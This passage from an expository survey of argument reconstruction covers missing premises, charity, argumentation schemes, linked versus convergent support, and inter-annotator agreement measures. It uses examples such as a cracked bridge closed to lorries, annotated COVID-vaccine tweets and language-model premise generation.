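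The method also does not always produce a single rule. Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legalised because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. An analyst could generalise over marijuana alone, or over alcohol too. Hitchcock prefers to generalise over both, because it seems fair to reply that the same reasoning would have legalised heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal. Generalising over "legal" as well would imply that marijuana should have every property of alcohol, including its chemistry. The analyst also has to decide what the rule's "any" covers. If it covers activities as well as substances, the argument would support legalising driving without a seat belt, on the grounds that hang-gliding is legal and no safer.

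Hitchcock settles these questions by context and plausibility, so the analyst still has to use judgement at the last step. *Inference Claims* (Hitchcock, 2011) keeps the general rule but requires it to support counterfactuals, meaning it must also hold for cases that might have occurred but didn't. That excludes rules that are true only by coincidence, but it doesn't establish whether the writer was thinking of bridges, road bridges or anything with beams.

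Govier objects that a general rule may attribute to writers claims they never made. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that, since nobody would find it shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, the limit could be lowered until it controlled population growth. Govier considers three premises that could fill the gap. The first, the associated conditional, only restates the inference. The second is that any operation permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. The third extends this from operations to all actions. The broader premises give a critic more to attack, but for that reason it is less clear that Hardin was relying on them.

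### What the writer is committed to

Another approach starts from the writer. The philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished assumptions that the arguer actually used from assumptions that the argument needs. He also distinguished "gap-fillers", which connect the premises to the conclusion, from "back-ups", which support a premise. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) illustrates the second distinction with a speaker who says that a certain wine isn't Port because Port would taste sweet. The back-up is that all Port is sweet, and the gap-filler is that this wine isn't sweet. In the bridge passage, "The inspectors were competent" is a back-up and "The beams may fail under heavy loads" is a gap-filler.

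Often the writer had no unstated premise in mind for an analyst to find. Hitchcock recalls concluding that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road. This was plainly an enthymeme, yet he was not aware of having left anything out.

Douglas Walton, and Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, therefore look for the writer's commitments, meaning what people bind themselves to by what they say. Cacean explains that commitments are easier to establish than intentions because they depend on the conversation, not on anyone's state of mind. Cacean still sides with Burke in treating commitments mainly as evidence of what the arguer meant.

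One way to apply the commitment test to the bridge passage is to ask what the writer could not deny without withdrawing the argument. If the writer denied that the cracks made the bridge more dangerous for lorries, there would be no apparent reason to mention the cracks. But the writer could deny that every bridge with two cracked beams should be closed to lorries, perhaps because some carry only light vans. The test therefore favours something like B's premise over the general rule.

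It doesn't establish B's exact wording, though. Govier points out that people are committed to whatever follows from their beliefs, but not to every claim that would imply those beliefs. A writer who wants the bridge closed to lorries is committed to closing it to ten-tonne lorries, but need not accept any particular account of the danger, such as that the beams will fail or that pieces of them will drop onto the path below.

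For the same reason, Govier thinks missing conclusions are easier to handle than missing premises. If an advertiser says that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's are bigger, an analyst can safely add the conclusion that Burger King's are better, because it follows from what the advertiser said.

Govier also warns against treating everything an argument takes for granted as a missing premise. The bridge passage assumes that there are lorries, that readers know what a beam is, and that "the bridge" refers to the same bridge throughout. The logician Irving Copi thought that "Al is older than Bill, and Bill is older than Charlie, so Al is older than Charlie" needed an extra premise about how "older than" works. Govier replies that the argument is valid as it stands. If analysts had to add every fact about what words mean, even the shortest argument would grow without end.

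### Charity and its limits

Under the principle of charity, the analyst should choose the reading that makes the best case for the writer. An analyst who knows that shallow cracks are often harmless might add that the cracks in the bridge are deep. This strengthens the argument, but the newspaper reported nothing about their depth. Cacean contrasts charity with the principle of accuracy, under which a reconstruction must match what the writer meant. Accuracy should come first when the aim is to describe a text. In practice, however, the two are hard to separate, because analysts often judge what a writer found plausible mainly by what they find plausible themselves. A structural engineer and a haulier may therefore supply different premises even if both are charitable to the writer.

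Charity may also lead analysts away from what writers assumed. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, Walton and Chris Reed observed in 2005 that unstated premises are often open to challenge, because speakers prefer not to state weak reasons. If so, an analyst who always supplies the strongest available premise will replace the weak ones that speakers wanted to hide.

In an introduction to a later edition, Govier compares strong charity to "steelmanning", the practice of answering the best version of an opponent's position. Some critics call steelmanning arrogant because it presumes that the analyst is the best judge of which version is best. Govier's main worry is that analysts easily mistake the appeal of a clear, valid reconstruction for evidence that it is accurate.

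### Argumentation schemes

Walton's argumentation schemes are templates for common kinds of reasoning that can fail when new facts come in. In the argument from consequences, for example, someone holds that an action will have bad results and concludes that nobody should take it. The analyst finds a scheme that fits the text, matches the stated claims to its slots, and fills in the rest.

With this scheme, the action in the bridge passage is letting lorries cross, and the empty slot is for a bad result. B's claim that the beams may fail fits that slot well. An analyst could also use the argument from sign, which treats one thing as evidence of another. The cracks are then a sign that the beams are weak, and the missing premise is about what cracks indicate. Both readings are close to B's, but only the first needs a claim about lorries.

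Even experienced users don't always choose the same scheme. Pastor and Oostdijk discuss a person who refuses the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. Their first paper classifies this as an argument from sign. Their follow-up, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), classifies it as an argument from negative consequences. Both papers supply nearly the same missing premise, that the vaccine causes infertility. The premise was obvious in this case, and the choice of scheme made little difference to it.

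### The straw man objection

An analyst using any of these methods attributes to the author a premise the author didn't write. In their 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes*, Walton, Reed and Fabrizio Macagno warn that this risks a straw man fallacy, distorting an argument in a way that makes it easier to refute. A haulier who reads the bridge passage as "Any cracked bridge should be closed to lorries" can easily refute it, but the newspaper never printed that claim.

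Defenders of reconstruction reply that clear rules limit the danger. If analysts must name the scheme and show how the text fits its slots, readers can see where the added premise came from and object to it. Distortion is still possible but easier to detect.

A more radical reply is to leave the gap alone. In *The Case of the Missing Premise*, Levi (1995) asks why anyone should suppose that it has to be filled. According to Govier, Levi thinks premises seem to be missing only because analysts force arguments into a list of premises and a conclusion. If Levi is right, the problem comes from requiring an explicit structure, which argument graphs also require.

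Hitchcock takes a middle position. He thinks an unstated rule for drawing the conclusion, not a further premise, connects the premises to the conclusion. If the rule were a missing premise, nearly all everyday arguments would be incomplete, including those of careful reasoners who weren't aware of omitting anything. Hitchcock keeps to this view in *Postscript (on material consequence)*, where he describes most supposed missing premises as statements of such rules. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, reaches the related conclusion that anyone who argues from P to c already claims implicitly that c is true if P is, and that a general statement such as "All men are mortal" supports that claim.

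A dialogue by Lewis Carroll shows why the difference between rules and premises matters. The Tortoise accepts A and B, and also accepts that if A and B are true, Z is true. But he won't accept Z until Achilles adds the premise that if all of those are true, Z is true. The Tortoise can then demand another such premise, and so on forever. At some point, a reasoner has to follow a rule without adding it as a premise.

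Given these positions, three analysts could agree on what a writer took for granted and still draw three different argument graphs. One who treats the missing link as a premise gives it a node, while one who treats it as a rule makes it part of the arrow and adds no node. A third, following Grennan, would draw "All men are mortal" as a claim that supports an arrow.

### What happens when people fill the gaps

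Early studies gave annotators a lot of freedom. In 2016, Filip Boltužić and Jan Šnajder had people write premises connecting claims from online debates to given conclusions. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, different annotators' wording overlapped by only 32 per cent. That is weak evidence of disagreement, since "Cracked beams are dangerous" and "Damaged girders can collapse" make a similar point but share no words. Two years later, Ivan Habernal and colleagues published 1,970 debate items, each with a missing warrant (a statement that connects a reason to a claim) and a plausible alternative to it. They measured agreement on other annotation steps, but not whether two people would have written the same warrant.

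*A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (Reisert, Inoue and colleagues, 2017) replaced free writing with a fixed list of patterns, most based on the argument from consequences. One pattern reads roughly "x is bad, because x promotes y and y is bad". For each of 270 support and attack arrows from short argumentative texts, two annotators chose the pattern that explained it and filled in x and y with phrases from the text, or chose "other" if no pattern fitted. Reisert and colleagues counted the two annotators' answers as a match if the patterns were the same or similar in meaning and the phrases overlapped.

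At first, the two annotators matched on 125 arrows, or 46.3 per cent. Each then marked which of the other's answers were acceptable, and they discussed the cases that remained.

| Stage | Arrows agreed, out of 270 | Of these, explained by a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 125 (46.3%) | 85 |
| After checking each other's answers | 203 (75.2%) | 154 |
| After discussion | 232 (85.9%) | 173 |

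The last column makes the result look less impressive. Working alone, the annotators gave the same positive explanation for only 85 of the 270 arrows (31 per cent). In the remaining matches, both had chosen "other".

Still, many of the early mismatches were compatible readings. One text argued that countries should abandon the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people. One annotator read this as saying that the death penalty harms something good (innocent people), and the other as saying that it promotes something bad (the conviction of innocent people). Each accepted the other's version. Each also rejected about as many of the other's answers as they accepted, or more, so they weren't simply being polite.

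Some of the mismatches that remained until the discussion arose instead because one annotator had chosen an explanation for its fit with common knowledge, whether or not it was the writer's reasoning. In these cases, the conflict between charity and accuracy affected the data.

### Pastor and Oostdijk's tweets

From an existing collection of English tweets, Pastor and Oostdijk selected 1,482, of which 1,169 were about COVID-19 vaccines and 313 about immigration. They had people decide whether each one contained an enthymeme. Their definition is unusually precise. P is the set of stated premises and c is the conclusion. The argument is an enthymeme if P does not entail c, written P ⊬ c. The annotator may then add missing premises, ΔP, and conditionals that express an argumentation scheme, ΔR. If the conclusion is missing, the annotator supplies that too, and c′ stands for the conclusion whether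 the writer stated it or not. The reconstruction is complete when

P ∪ ΔP ∪ ΔR ⊢ c′

which means that the stated premises and the additions together entail the conclusion.

One tweet cites the US health official Deborah Birx, who had said that nobody had proven the vaccine would prevent infection. The writer concludes that this was unproven. The scheme is the argument from position to know, so the annotator adds the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. The annotator also adds the conditional premise that if she is in a position to know and says it was unproven, then it was unproven.

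This conditional is the associated conditional again, for a slightly larger set of premises. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that the validity requirement imposes almost no constraint by itself. They use it to check that no step is missing, and rely on the scheme to limit what annotators may add. The useful result is the premise about Birx's expertise, which a reader can dispute.

Simpler tweets don't need a scheme. One writer argues that a vaccine isn't a classic vaccine because a woman caught the disease she was vaccinated against. In symbols, the premise that Pastor and Oostdijk add is just "if P, then c", but they word it as a rule about "someone" who gets sick rather than about this woman, which makes it a generalisation of Hitchcock's kind.

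The missing part of an argument also had to take a stance on vaccines or immigration. At least two premises had to share a term, the argument had to fit a recognisable scheme, and the tweet had to state at least two parts of the argument. Annotators could supply only one unstated claim, apart from commonsense premises the argument needed, and could not count a conditional that merely restated the inference. They put arguments with a neutral missing premise in the "none" category, so the 502 tweets labelled as enthymemes do not measure how often people leave premises out.

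Pastor and Oostdijk developed these rules with three master's students, who labelled 156 tweets in four rounds. In the first round, chance-corrected agreement was 0.018, hardly better than guessing. From the second round on, the students had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion and identify its scheme. For the third, Pastor and Oostdijk listed the subtopics that an unstated claim could be about. Agreement reached 0.454 in that round but fell to 0.310 in the fourth.

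They attribute the fall to one student whose work got worse in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and who did not take part in the main study. This explanation doesn't quite fit their figures. In the fourth round, that student agreed closely with one of the other two (0.746), so most of the disagreement must have involved the third student. Some of the rise and fall may also be chance, because each round had only about 40 tweets, all of them new.

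In the main study, agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.516 across the 1,296 tweets that three annotators labelled independently. It dropped to 0.453 when they also had to agree on whether a premise or a conclusion was missing. Annotators labelled only about seven or eight tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day excruciating.

Annotators had the most trouble with missing conclusions. Only 63 tweets got that label, and the votes were unanimous for 11 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent of the tweets with a missing premise. Govier's view that missing conclusions are easier to supply applies to cases where an analyst already knows that certain statements are premises, so this result only seems to contradict it. Somebody reading an angry tweet first has to decide whether it is an argument at all.

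The score of 0.516 also measures only agreement on labels. Two people can agree that a tweet contains an enthymeme and disagree about what is missing. One tweet expresses outrage at officials for allegedly using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children, and claims that it is all about "socialist control". One annotator took the false data as the reason for the outrage. Another reconstructed a larger argument in which manipulating data and blocking further studies served a political agenda. A third found no enthymeme. The score counts the first two as agreeing, so agreement on the missing premises was probably lower than 0.516 suggests.

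### Can software detect a gap?

In their follow-up, Pastor and Oostdijk trained language models to detect which tweets contained an enthymeme, without having to supply the missing part. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for tweets with and without an enthymeme. A model that always answered "none" would score 0.398. Their models scored about 0.67 whether trained on 300 tweets or 1,334. Adding information about each tweet's structure made no real difference, and neither did training on the full split of votes instead of the majority label.

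Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that the limit may come from the task, since the votes were split on 37 per cent of the tweets and the models made most of their errors on those. That is plausible, but the trained models were all versions of DeBERTa, which is far smaller than today's leading systems, so the result doesn't show that larger models would have the same limit.

The two papers also describe the votes differently. According to the follow-up, five annotators labelled every tweet, but according to the first paper, only 186 tweets had five independent labels. The other 1,296 had three, plus two votes from validators who had seen the original annotations and could endorse one of them. The first paper is probably right, because its account is much more detailed and includes a table of who labelled which tweets. Validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with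 each other, so five independent readers would probably have split on more than 37 per cent of the tweets.

### One premise or six

An analyst who finds a gap in an argument still has to decide how many premises to add. Govier tried to add premises that would make a short argument about common sense in Voltaire's time valid, without using the associated conditional ("if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true") or a generalisation of it. After five additions, she still wasn't sure she had succeeded.

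Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, compared filling the same gaps with a single connecting premise and with a chain of six. They gave a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts, told it whether the first statement in each pair supported or attacked the second, and had it write the premises. Other software translated the sentences into logical formulas, treating parts with similar meanings as the same. A solver then checked whether the premises entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

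In one pair, the reason is "Landfills also produce a lot of odor" and the claim is "Landfills are bad for handling our trash". The model's single premise was that odour is a negative environmental impact. The longer version had six steps: odour indicates poor decomposition, decomposition releases harmful gases, the gases pollute the air, air pollution harms health, health hazards show that waste management is inadequate, and inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution. Feng and Hunter dropped the sixth step from every chain because it often repeated the claim.

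They tested 420 pairs, divided equally between support, attack and no relation, so guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. With no added premises, the software identified the relation correctly in 42.6 per cent of pairs. With one premise, accuracy rose to 51.2 per cent. With the chains, accuracy peaked at 55.5 per cent after four steps and fell slightly at five.

The improvement is real but hard to interpret. The model had the right answer when it wrote the premises, and it wrote none for unrelated pairs, so the presence of an added premise was a clue that the pair was related. A longer chain also gives the software more phrases to match with the claim, and the later steps nearly restate it. Feng and Hunter also didn't test whether the original writers would have accepted any of the premises. The experiment shows that extra premises can help software recover a relation that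 someone has already identified, but it can't show that four is the right number of steps.

In the landfill example, the chain introduces gases, air pollution and health, none of which the single premise mentions, so it is not just a more detailed version of that premise. Someone who thinks landfill smells are unpleasant but harmless could accept the single premise and reject the chain. Each new inference also has its own gap. For example, getting from "Odor indicates poor waste decomposition" to harmful gases requires chemistry that the chain leaves out.

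An analyst could expand B's claim that the beams may fail under heavy loads in the same way, into a chain of premises about how deep the cracks are, how much strength the steel has lost, what a loaded lorry weighs and how much the beams can still carry. An engineer might accept B's claim but reject the chain because one of its figures was wrong.

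## Deciding which claims support which

Once analysts have settled which claims an argument contains, they still have to draw arrows showing which claims support or attack which others. Two people can start from the same list of claims and draw different arrows.

### Serial, linked and independent support

In an example from *Walton on Argument Structure* (Goddu, 2007), the temperature has dropped below freezing, so the water on the roads has frozen. George is also very tired, so he should not drive home tonight. The claim about the temperature supports the claim about ice, which in turn supports the claim that George should not drive, a chain called serial support.

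The ice and the tiredness both support the conclusion directly, but the wording fits two readings of how they do so. They could be independent (philosophers usually say "convergent"), since either might be reason enough to stay put. Or they could be linked, if the speaker thinks George could manage an icy road when alert or a dry road when tired, but not an icy road when tired.

Goddu describes the task as sorting premises into groups, each of which is one reason. Two premises can be grouped in two ways, three in five ways and four in fifteen, so the bridge passage, with three premises, allows five groupings. These counts assume that no premise belongs to more than one group, but a premise can. For example, the premises might be that George is tired, that George is ill, and that anyone tired or ill should stay at home. The third premise combines with each of the other two to form a separate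 reason.

Analysts can also disagree about serial support, where one reason supports another. Cacean discusses a one-sentence argument that the gene-editing tool CRISPR/Cas9 should not be used to cure certain inherited diseases because the risks, including off-target and epigenetic effects, are too high. An analyst could count three reasons, with the two effects supporting the claim that the risks are too high. Or the analyst could count only the two effects as reasons and read the word "risks" as explaining why they matter.

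Morio and Fujita (2018), in *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture*, found that people annotating a Japanese civic discussion were especially likely to disagree about serial links. They redrew each chain so that every premise pointed straight at the final claim, which improved agreement. But the new arrows can change what the argument depends on. If the roads are dry, the cold no longer gives George a reason to stay at home, but the redrawn graph would still show it as one.

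### What an attack is aimed at

An objection to an argument can have three kinds of target. An undermining objection denies a premise, and a rebutting objection denies the conclusion. An undercutting objection accepts the premises but denies that they support the conclusion. These are all objections to the bridge argument:

- *Undermining:* The cracks are only in the paint.
- *Rebutting:* The bridge should stay open to lorries, because the hospital depends on their deliveries.
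- *Undercutting:* Cracks that shallow don't weaken a beam.

Analyst A's graph has no node for the undercutting objection to attack, so the objection's arrow has to point to another arrow, the one from the cracks to the conclusion. If an analyst has added the premise that such cracks weaken beams, the objection becomes a denial of that premise. Betz's theory of dialectical structures, which Cacean uses, requires analysts to make every argument deductively valid. Every doubt about a step then becomes a doubt about a premise, so analysts need no undercutting arrows.

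The wording of a rule can also change which part of an argument an objection targets. In a stock example, someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and someone else objects that Tweety is a penguin. If the rule is "Birds can fly", the objection undercuts the inference by pointing out an exception. If the rule is "Birds that are not penguins can fly", the argument needs the premise that Tweety is not a penguin, and the objection undermines that premise. Cacean thinks the first wording is clearly right here, but expects people's intuitions to differ in harder cases.

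### Cacean's affirmative action example

Cacean uses a longer example to test whether careful reconstruction can settle what an objection attacks. A text recommends that governments use affirmative action to help minorities who are under-represented in higher education, business and politics. It later reports the objection that affirmative action can damage a country's development, which "helps neither majorities nor minorities". The objection could attack the recommendation itself or the reason given for it. To decide, Cacean writes out both readings in full and keeps the more plausible one.

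The reason itself needs several unstated premises before it supports the recommendation:

1. Governments ought to end the under-representation of minorities.
2. Affirmative action would end it.
3. No better means is available.
4. The side effects are negligible compared with the benefit.
5. Governments ought to take any measure that meets these conditions.

If the objection attacks the recommendation, it runs roughly as follows. In some countries affirmative action would damage the economy, and a damaged economy prevents governments from helping minorities. Governments should help minorities and should not do anything that prevents this. So not all governments should use affirmative action.

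If the objection attacks the reason, it targets the fourth premise. It rests on the same economic damage and on the further claim that this damage is not negligible compared with the benefit of ending under-representation.

Cacean finds no conclusive grounds for choosing. The attack on the recommendation needs the premise that governments have a duty to help minorities, apparently whatever the cost. The attack on the reason needs the premise that the damage outweighs the benefit, which depends on how bad the damage is. Analysts with different political values will judge these premises differently. Cacean also tries Carneades, a model of argument that uses Walton's argumentation schemes and doesn't require strict validity. The premises are slightly different in that model, but the choice is no easier.

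Analysts also have to decide what the nodes are before they can link them. The words "to help minorities" may give a reason for the policy or just describe it. If they only describe it, the text contains no reason for the objection to attack, so the objection must attack the recommendation.

Cacean's reconstruction also seems to hide a third possibility by rewording one premise. The text says that the policy is meant to *help minorities*, but the reconstruction says that it is meant to *end under-representation*. With the original wording, an objection that the policy leads to something that helps neither majorities nor minorities directly challenges the premise that the policy would achieve its goal. That reading is arguably the closest to the text.

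An objection that defeats the reason removes the recommendation's support in this passage, but the recommendation could still be right. If the objection instead defeats the recommendation, then the recommendation is wrong as a general rule, even if affirmative action does end under-representation.

### Tests for linked support

Most tests for linked support involve removing one premise and checking how much support remains for the conclusion. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) discusses five tests that Walton had collected. In four of them, the analyst treats one premise as either false or unknown, and counts the premises as linked if the conclusion then has either no support or not enough. In the fifth, premises are linked if they give much more support together than separately.

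These tests can disagree about a very simple argument. Conway (1991), in *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments*, gives the example of a woman who must be in either the living room or the bedroom. She isn't in the living room, so she must be in the bedroom. Conway points out that the first premise alone makes the conclusion 50 per cent likely, while the second alone makes it slightly more likely than before, by ruling out one place.

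| Test: the premises are linked if… | Result for this argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| one is false and no support remains | If either premise is false while the other is true, she can't be in the bedroom | Linked |
| one is false and too little support remains | As above | Linked |
| one is set aside and no support remains | The other premise still gives some support | Independent |
| one is set aside and too little support remains | At best, the conclusion is 50 per cent likely | Linked |
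| they give much more support together than separately | Together they make the conclusion certain | Linked |

Nearly everyone would draw these premises as linked, so the example counts against the third test. But the fifth test has a problem with a different example. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) gives an argument with 26 premises, from "Queen Anne is rich" to "Queen Zenobia is rich", and the conclusion that all queens are rich. The premises together give far more support than any one of them, so the fifth test makes them linked. Yet the argument would be hardly any weaker if one queen turned out not to belong on the list.

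Vorobej proposes a test with three levels of support: conclusive, partial and none. Premises are linked if removing at least one of them lowers the level. The living-room argument drops from conclusive to partial support when it loses a premise, so its premises are linked. Removing a premise from the argument about queens leaves its support partial, so its premises are independent.

On this test, A's three reasons for closing the bridge are independent, because removing any one leaves partial support. But if an analyst adds a single rule that makes the three facts together prove the conclusion, removing one fact lowers the support from conclusive to partial, so the premises become linked. Vorobej accepts that nearly all valid arguments count as linked. An analyst who makes arguments valid before testing them has therefore largely decided the result.

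Yu and Zenker's more basic objection is that these tests require analysts to judge an argument's strength before drawing it, when they are supposed to draw it first. For example, someone infers that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. If either fact alone is enough to support the conclusion, the premises are independent. But a reader who thinks a shower could just as easily explain the hair may find that fact insufficient, and one of the tests then makes the premises linked. The graph therefore depends on the reader's opinion of the argument, although supporters and critics are supposed to be able to draw the same one.

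### A test that avoids judging strength

In *Reply to Yu and Zenker*, Freeman (2024) answers that people can see that one claim is relevant to another without judging how much support it gives. Suppose someone says that Martina will get a scholarship because she scored in the 98th percentile. If the listener asks why that is relevant, the speaker can answer that anyone with such a score gets one, and the two premises are linked. If the listener instead asks for another reason, the speaker might say that Martina is a gifted soccer player, which is a premise independent of the score.

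Freeman also offers a formal test, in which premises are linked if they together fit a rule of inference and share a concept that does not appear in the conclusion. In the linked version of Martina's case, that concept is scoring in the 98th percentile.

This test avoids judgements of strength, but its result depends on whether the analyst writes down an unstated rule. In an argument from Conway, Nadine is a platypus because she lays eggs and suckles her young. Many animals do one or the other, but only platypuses and spiny anteaters do both, so each premise is weak alone but the two are strong together. Under Freeman's formal test they are still independent, because they share only Nadine, who also appears in the conclusion. If the analyst adds the premise that animals which lay eggs and suckle their young are platypuses, it shares laying eggs with one original premise and suckling with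 the other, so all three are linked.

Cacean describes this pattern in general terms. Hitchcock's view that the missing link is usually a rule, not a premise, therefore affects whether premises count as linked as well as the number of nodes. Two analysts who agree on the rule can still disagree about whether the stated premises are linked if only one of them writes the rule down as a premise.

### How earlier choices change the links

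Analysts who always write the missing link as a premise can still choose different links. Suppose two analysts agree that the cracks and the repair date support closing the bridge to lorries. One adds a single premise, that a bridge with cracked main beams and no full repair for decades should be closed, which makes the two facts linked. The other adds a premise for each fact, that a bridge with cracked main beams should be closed and that a bridge with no full repair for decades should be closed, which makes the facts independent. The newspaper's wording doesn't show which analyst is right.

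How an analyst cuts the text into claims also affects the links between them. Analyst B kept the cracks and the repair date in one node, so B's graph has one arrow where A's has two, and B never had to decide whether the facts were linked. But B's node works as if they were, because a statement joined by "and" is false if either half is false. An error in the repair date makes the whole node false, even if the cracks are real.

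### What a single objection can refute

Goddu (2006) writes in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* that both Freeman and Walton defend the distinction because critics can use it to determine how much they have to refute. One false premise defeats an argument whose premises are linked, but if the premises are independent, the remaining ones still support the conclusion.

The bridge passage can be drawn both ways. In A's graph, the cracks, the repair date and the detour are three independent reasons. In a fully linked graph, they form a single reason. This reading fits if the writer is weighing danger against inconvenience and relying on an unstated rule that a bridge should be closed to lorries if its main beams are cracked, it has gone decades without a full repair, and the detour is short.

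| Objection | Independent premises | Linked premises |
|---|---|---|
| The cracks are only in the paint. | Two reasons remain. | The argument fails. |
| The last full repair was in 2015. | Two reasons remain. | The argument fails. |
| The detour takes forty minutes. | Two reasons remain. | The argument fails. |

Any one of these objections is enough on the linked graph, but a critic who attacks only the premises needs all three on the independent graph.

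The difference can be large even when every premise is probably true. Suppose each of the three has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more likely. A linked argument needs all three, and the chance that all are true is 73 per cent. If the premises are independent reasons, the conclusion keeps some support as long as at least one is true, and the chance of that is 99.9 per cent. That isn't the probability that the bridge should be closed, because a true premise may still be a weak reason.

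A linked graph can also make refutation too easy. Suppose the last full repair was in 1989, not 1988. The argument formally fails because one premise is false, but the case for closing the bridge is just as good as before. A fair critic would correct the date and reassess the argument.

Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, warns against assuming that one false premise always defeats a linked argument. His example has three premises: if Mars had life, its atmosphere would be in an unstable equilibrium; its atmosphere is not in an unstable equilibrium; and Mars is an asteroid. The conclusion is that there is no life on Mars. The third premise is false, but the first two prove the conclusion without it.

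### Whether to drop the distinction

Stephen Thomas introduced the terms "linked" and "convergent" as a pair in a logic textbook in the 1970s. Hitchcock observes that many later textbooks explain the distinction in one short section and never use it again. Conway and Goddu argue that analysts don't need the distinction.

Goddu mainly argues that a critic can't tell from an argument's form which premises to refute. One example is the argument that a die is a cube because it is red and shows an odd number. Goddu describes different collections of dice that the die might have come from. The example works with other numbers, but not quite with the published ones, because every die that isn't a cube has only even numbers, so an odd number alone proves that the die is a cube.

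Suppose somebody picks a die at random from one of these boxes and rolls it:

| Contents of the box | Chance of a cube if we know only that it is red | Chance of a cube if we know only that it shows an odd number | Chance if we know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 red four-sided dice with only even numbers, 8 blue four-sided dice with only odd numbers, 1 ordinary red cube | 11% | 6% | 100% |
| 8 ordinary red cubes, 8 ordinary blue cubes, 1 red four-sided die with only even numbers, 1 blue four-sided die with only odd numbers | 89% | 89% | 100% |

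With the first box, the argument fails if a critic refutes either premise. With the second, either premise alone gives enough support if we need only 85 per cent confidence, so the critic has to refute both. If we need certainty, the critic needs to refute only one. The same argument can therefore require different refutations, depending on background facts and how much support the situation requires.

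Goddu instead proposes asking whether all the premises together give enough support, checking each premise, removing any that fail, and asking the same question of the rest. Conway compares this to a jury that has to disregard one witness and decide the case on the remaining evidence. Goddu shows that this procedure never requires anyone to decide which premises are linked.

Hitchcock keeps the distinction but expects less of it. He thinks it mainly describes how premises in fact support a conclusion, and that for some arguments there may be no correct answer about whether the premises are linked. The distinction is still useful when someone has to weigh many separate considerations, such as when deciding whether to move to another city for a better job. They can then ask whether each consideration is relevant at all, which makes little sense to ask about one premise of a linked pair.

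Goddu's procedure is the safer guide for refutation because it makes the critic look at the premises that remain. But it only works for someone who can see all the premises and reassess them together, and a debate judge who rules on a single subclaim cannot do that.

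## Measuring how far analysts agree

Analysts who graph the same text can differ over where to divide it, what to add and which arrows to draw. Corpus builders measure these differences by having several people annotate the same texts separately and comparing the results. Most of the scores they report are chance-corrected, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

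### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose a text allows 100 possible links between its claims. Two analysts each draw 20 of them, and 12 links appear in both graphs.

| | Second analyst draws the link | Second analyst doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst draws the link | 12 | 8 |
| First analyst doesn't | 8 | 72 |

The analysts made the same decision about 84 of the 100 possible links, so their raw agreement is 84 per cent. But two people who each drew 20 links at random would also agree about most of the 100. The chance that both would draw a given link is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the chance that both would leave it out is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 68 per cent.

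Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how much of the remaining 32 points the analysts achieved. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula, where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Together, the two analysts drew 28 different links, and only 12 of these, or 43 per cent, are in both graphs. The result above therefore does not mean that they share half their links.

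Analysts are less likely to agree on a whole chain of reasons than on a single link. If each link in the first graph has a 0.6 probability of reappearing in the second (12 out of 20), independently of the others, a path of three links has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, of reappearing complete. Real links are probably not independent, since one decision about what the writer meant can change several links at once, as B's reading of the detour did.

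Kappa also depends on how many links the researchers count as possible. If the same two graphs came from a text with 1,000 possible links, kappa would be 0.59, because the analysts would agree on 900 more links that neither drew. With 40 possible links, kappa would be 0.20.

Some researchers avoid this problem by using F1, which ignores the links that neither analyst drew. F1 is twice the number of shared links divided by the sum of the two analysts' link counts, or 24 / 40 = 0.60. Others use Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable than kappa when one label is much more common than the rest. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and gives these two graphs a score of 0.76. The same two graphs can therefore score 0.43, 0.50, 0.60, 0.76 or 0.84, depending on the measure.

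### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. If Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, then

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the example, the analysts disagree about 16 per cent of the links and would disagree about 32 per cent by chance, so alpha is also 0.50, apart from a tiny correction for sample size. Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ more when one analyst draws many more links than the other, because alpha pools everyone's labels to estimate chance disagreement, while kappa keeps each analyst's labels separate.

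Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and the related Fleiss' kappa handles more. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. *Ranking the annotators* (Peldszus and Stede, 2013) used this weighting for 26 students who had labelled the parts of some short arguments. Confusing two kinds of support counted as a smaller disagreement than confusing support with attack. On the most detailed labels, the students' kappa was 0.38 and their weighted alpha was 0.43.

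Both measures can give low scores despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), language models labelled argument relations in several genres. Most relations in the legal and everyday texts were inferences, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Raw agreement was highest in these genres, but the high level of agreement expected by chance lowered alpha.

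### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Kappa needs a fixed list of items to label. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) points out that no such list exists when annotators decide how many passages to mark and where each one starts and ends.

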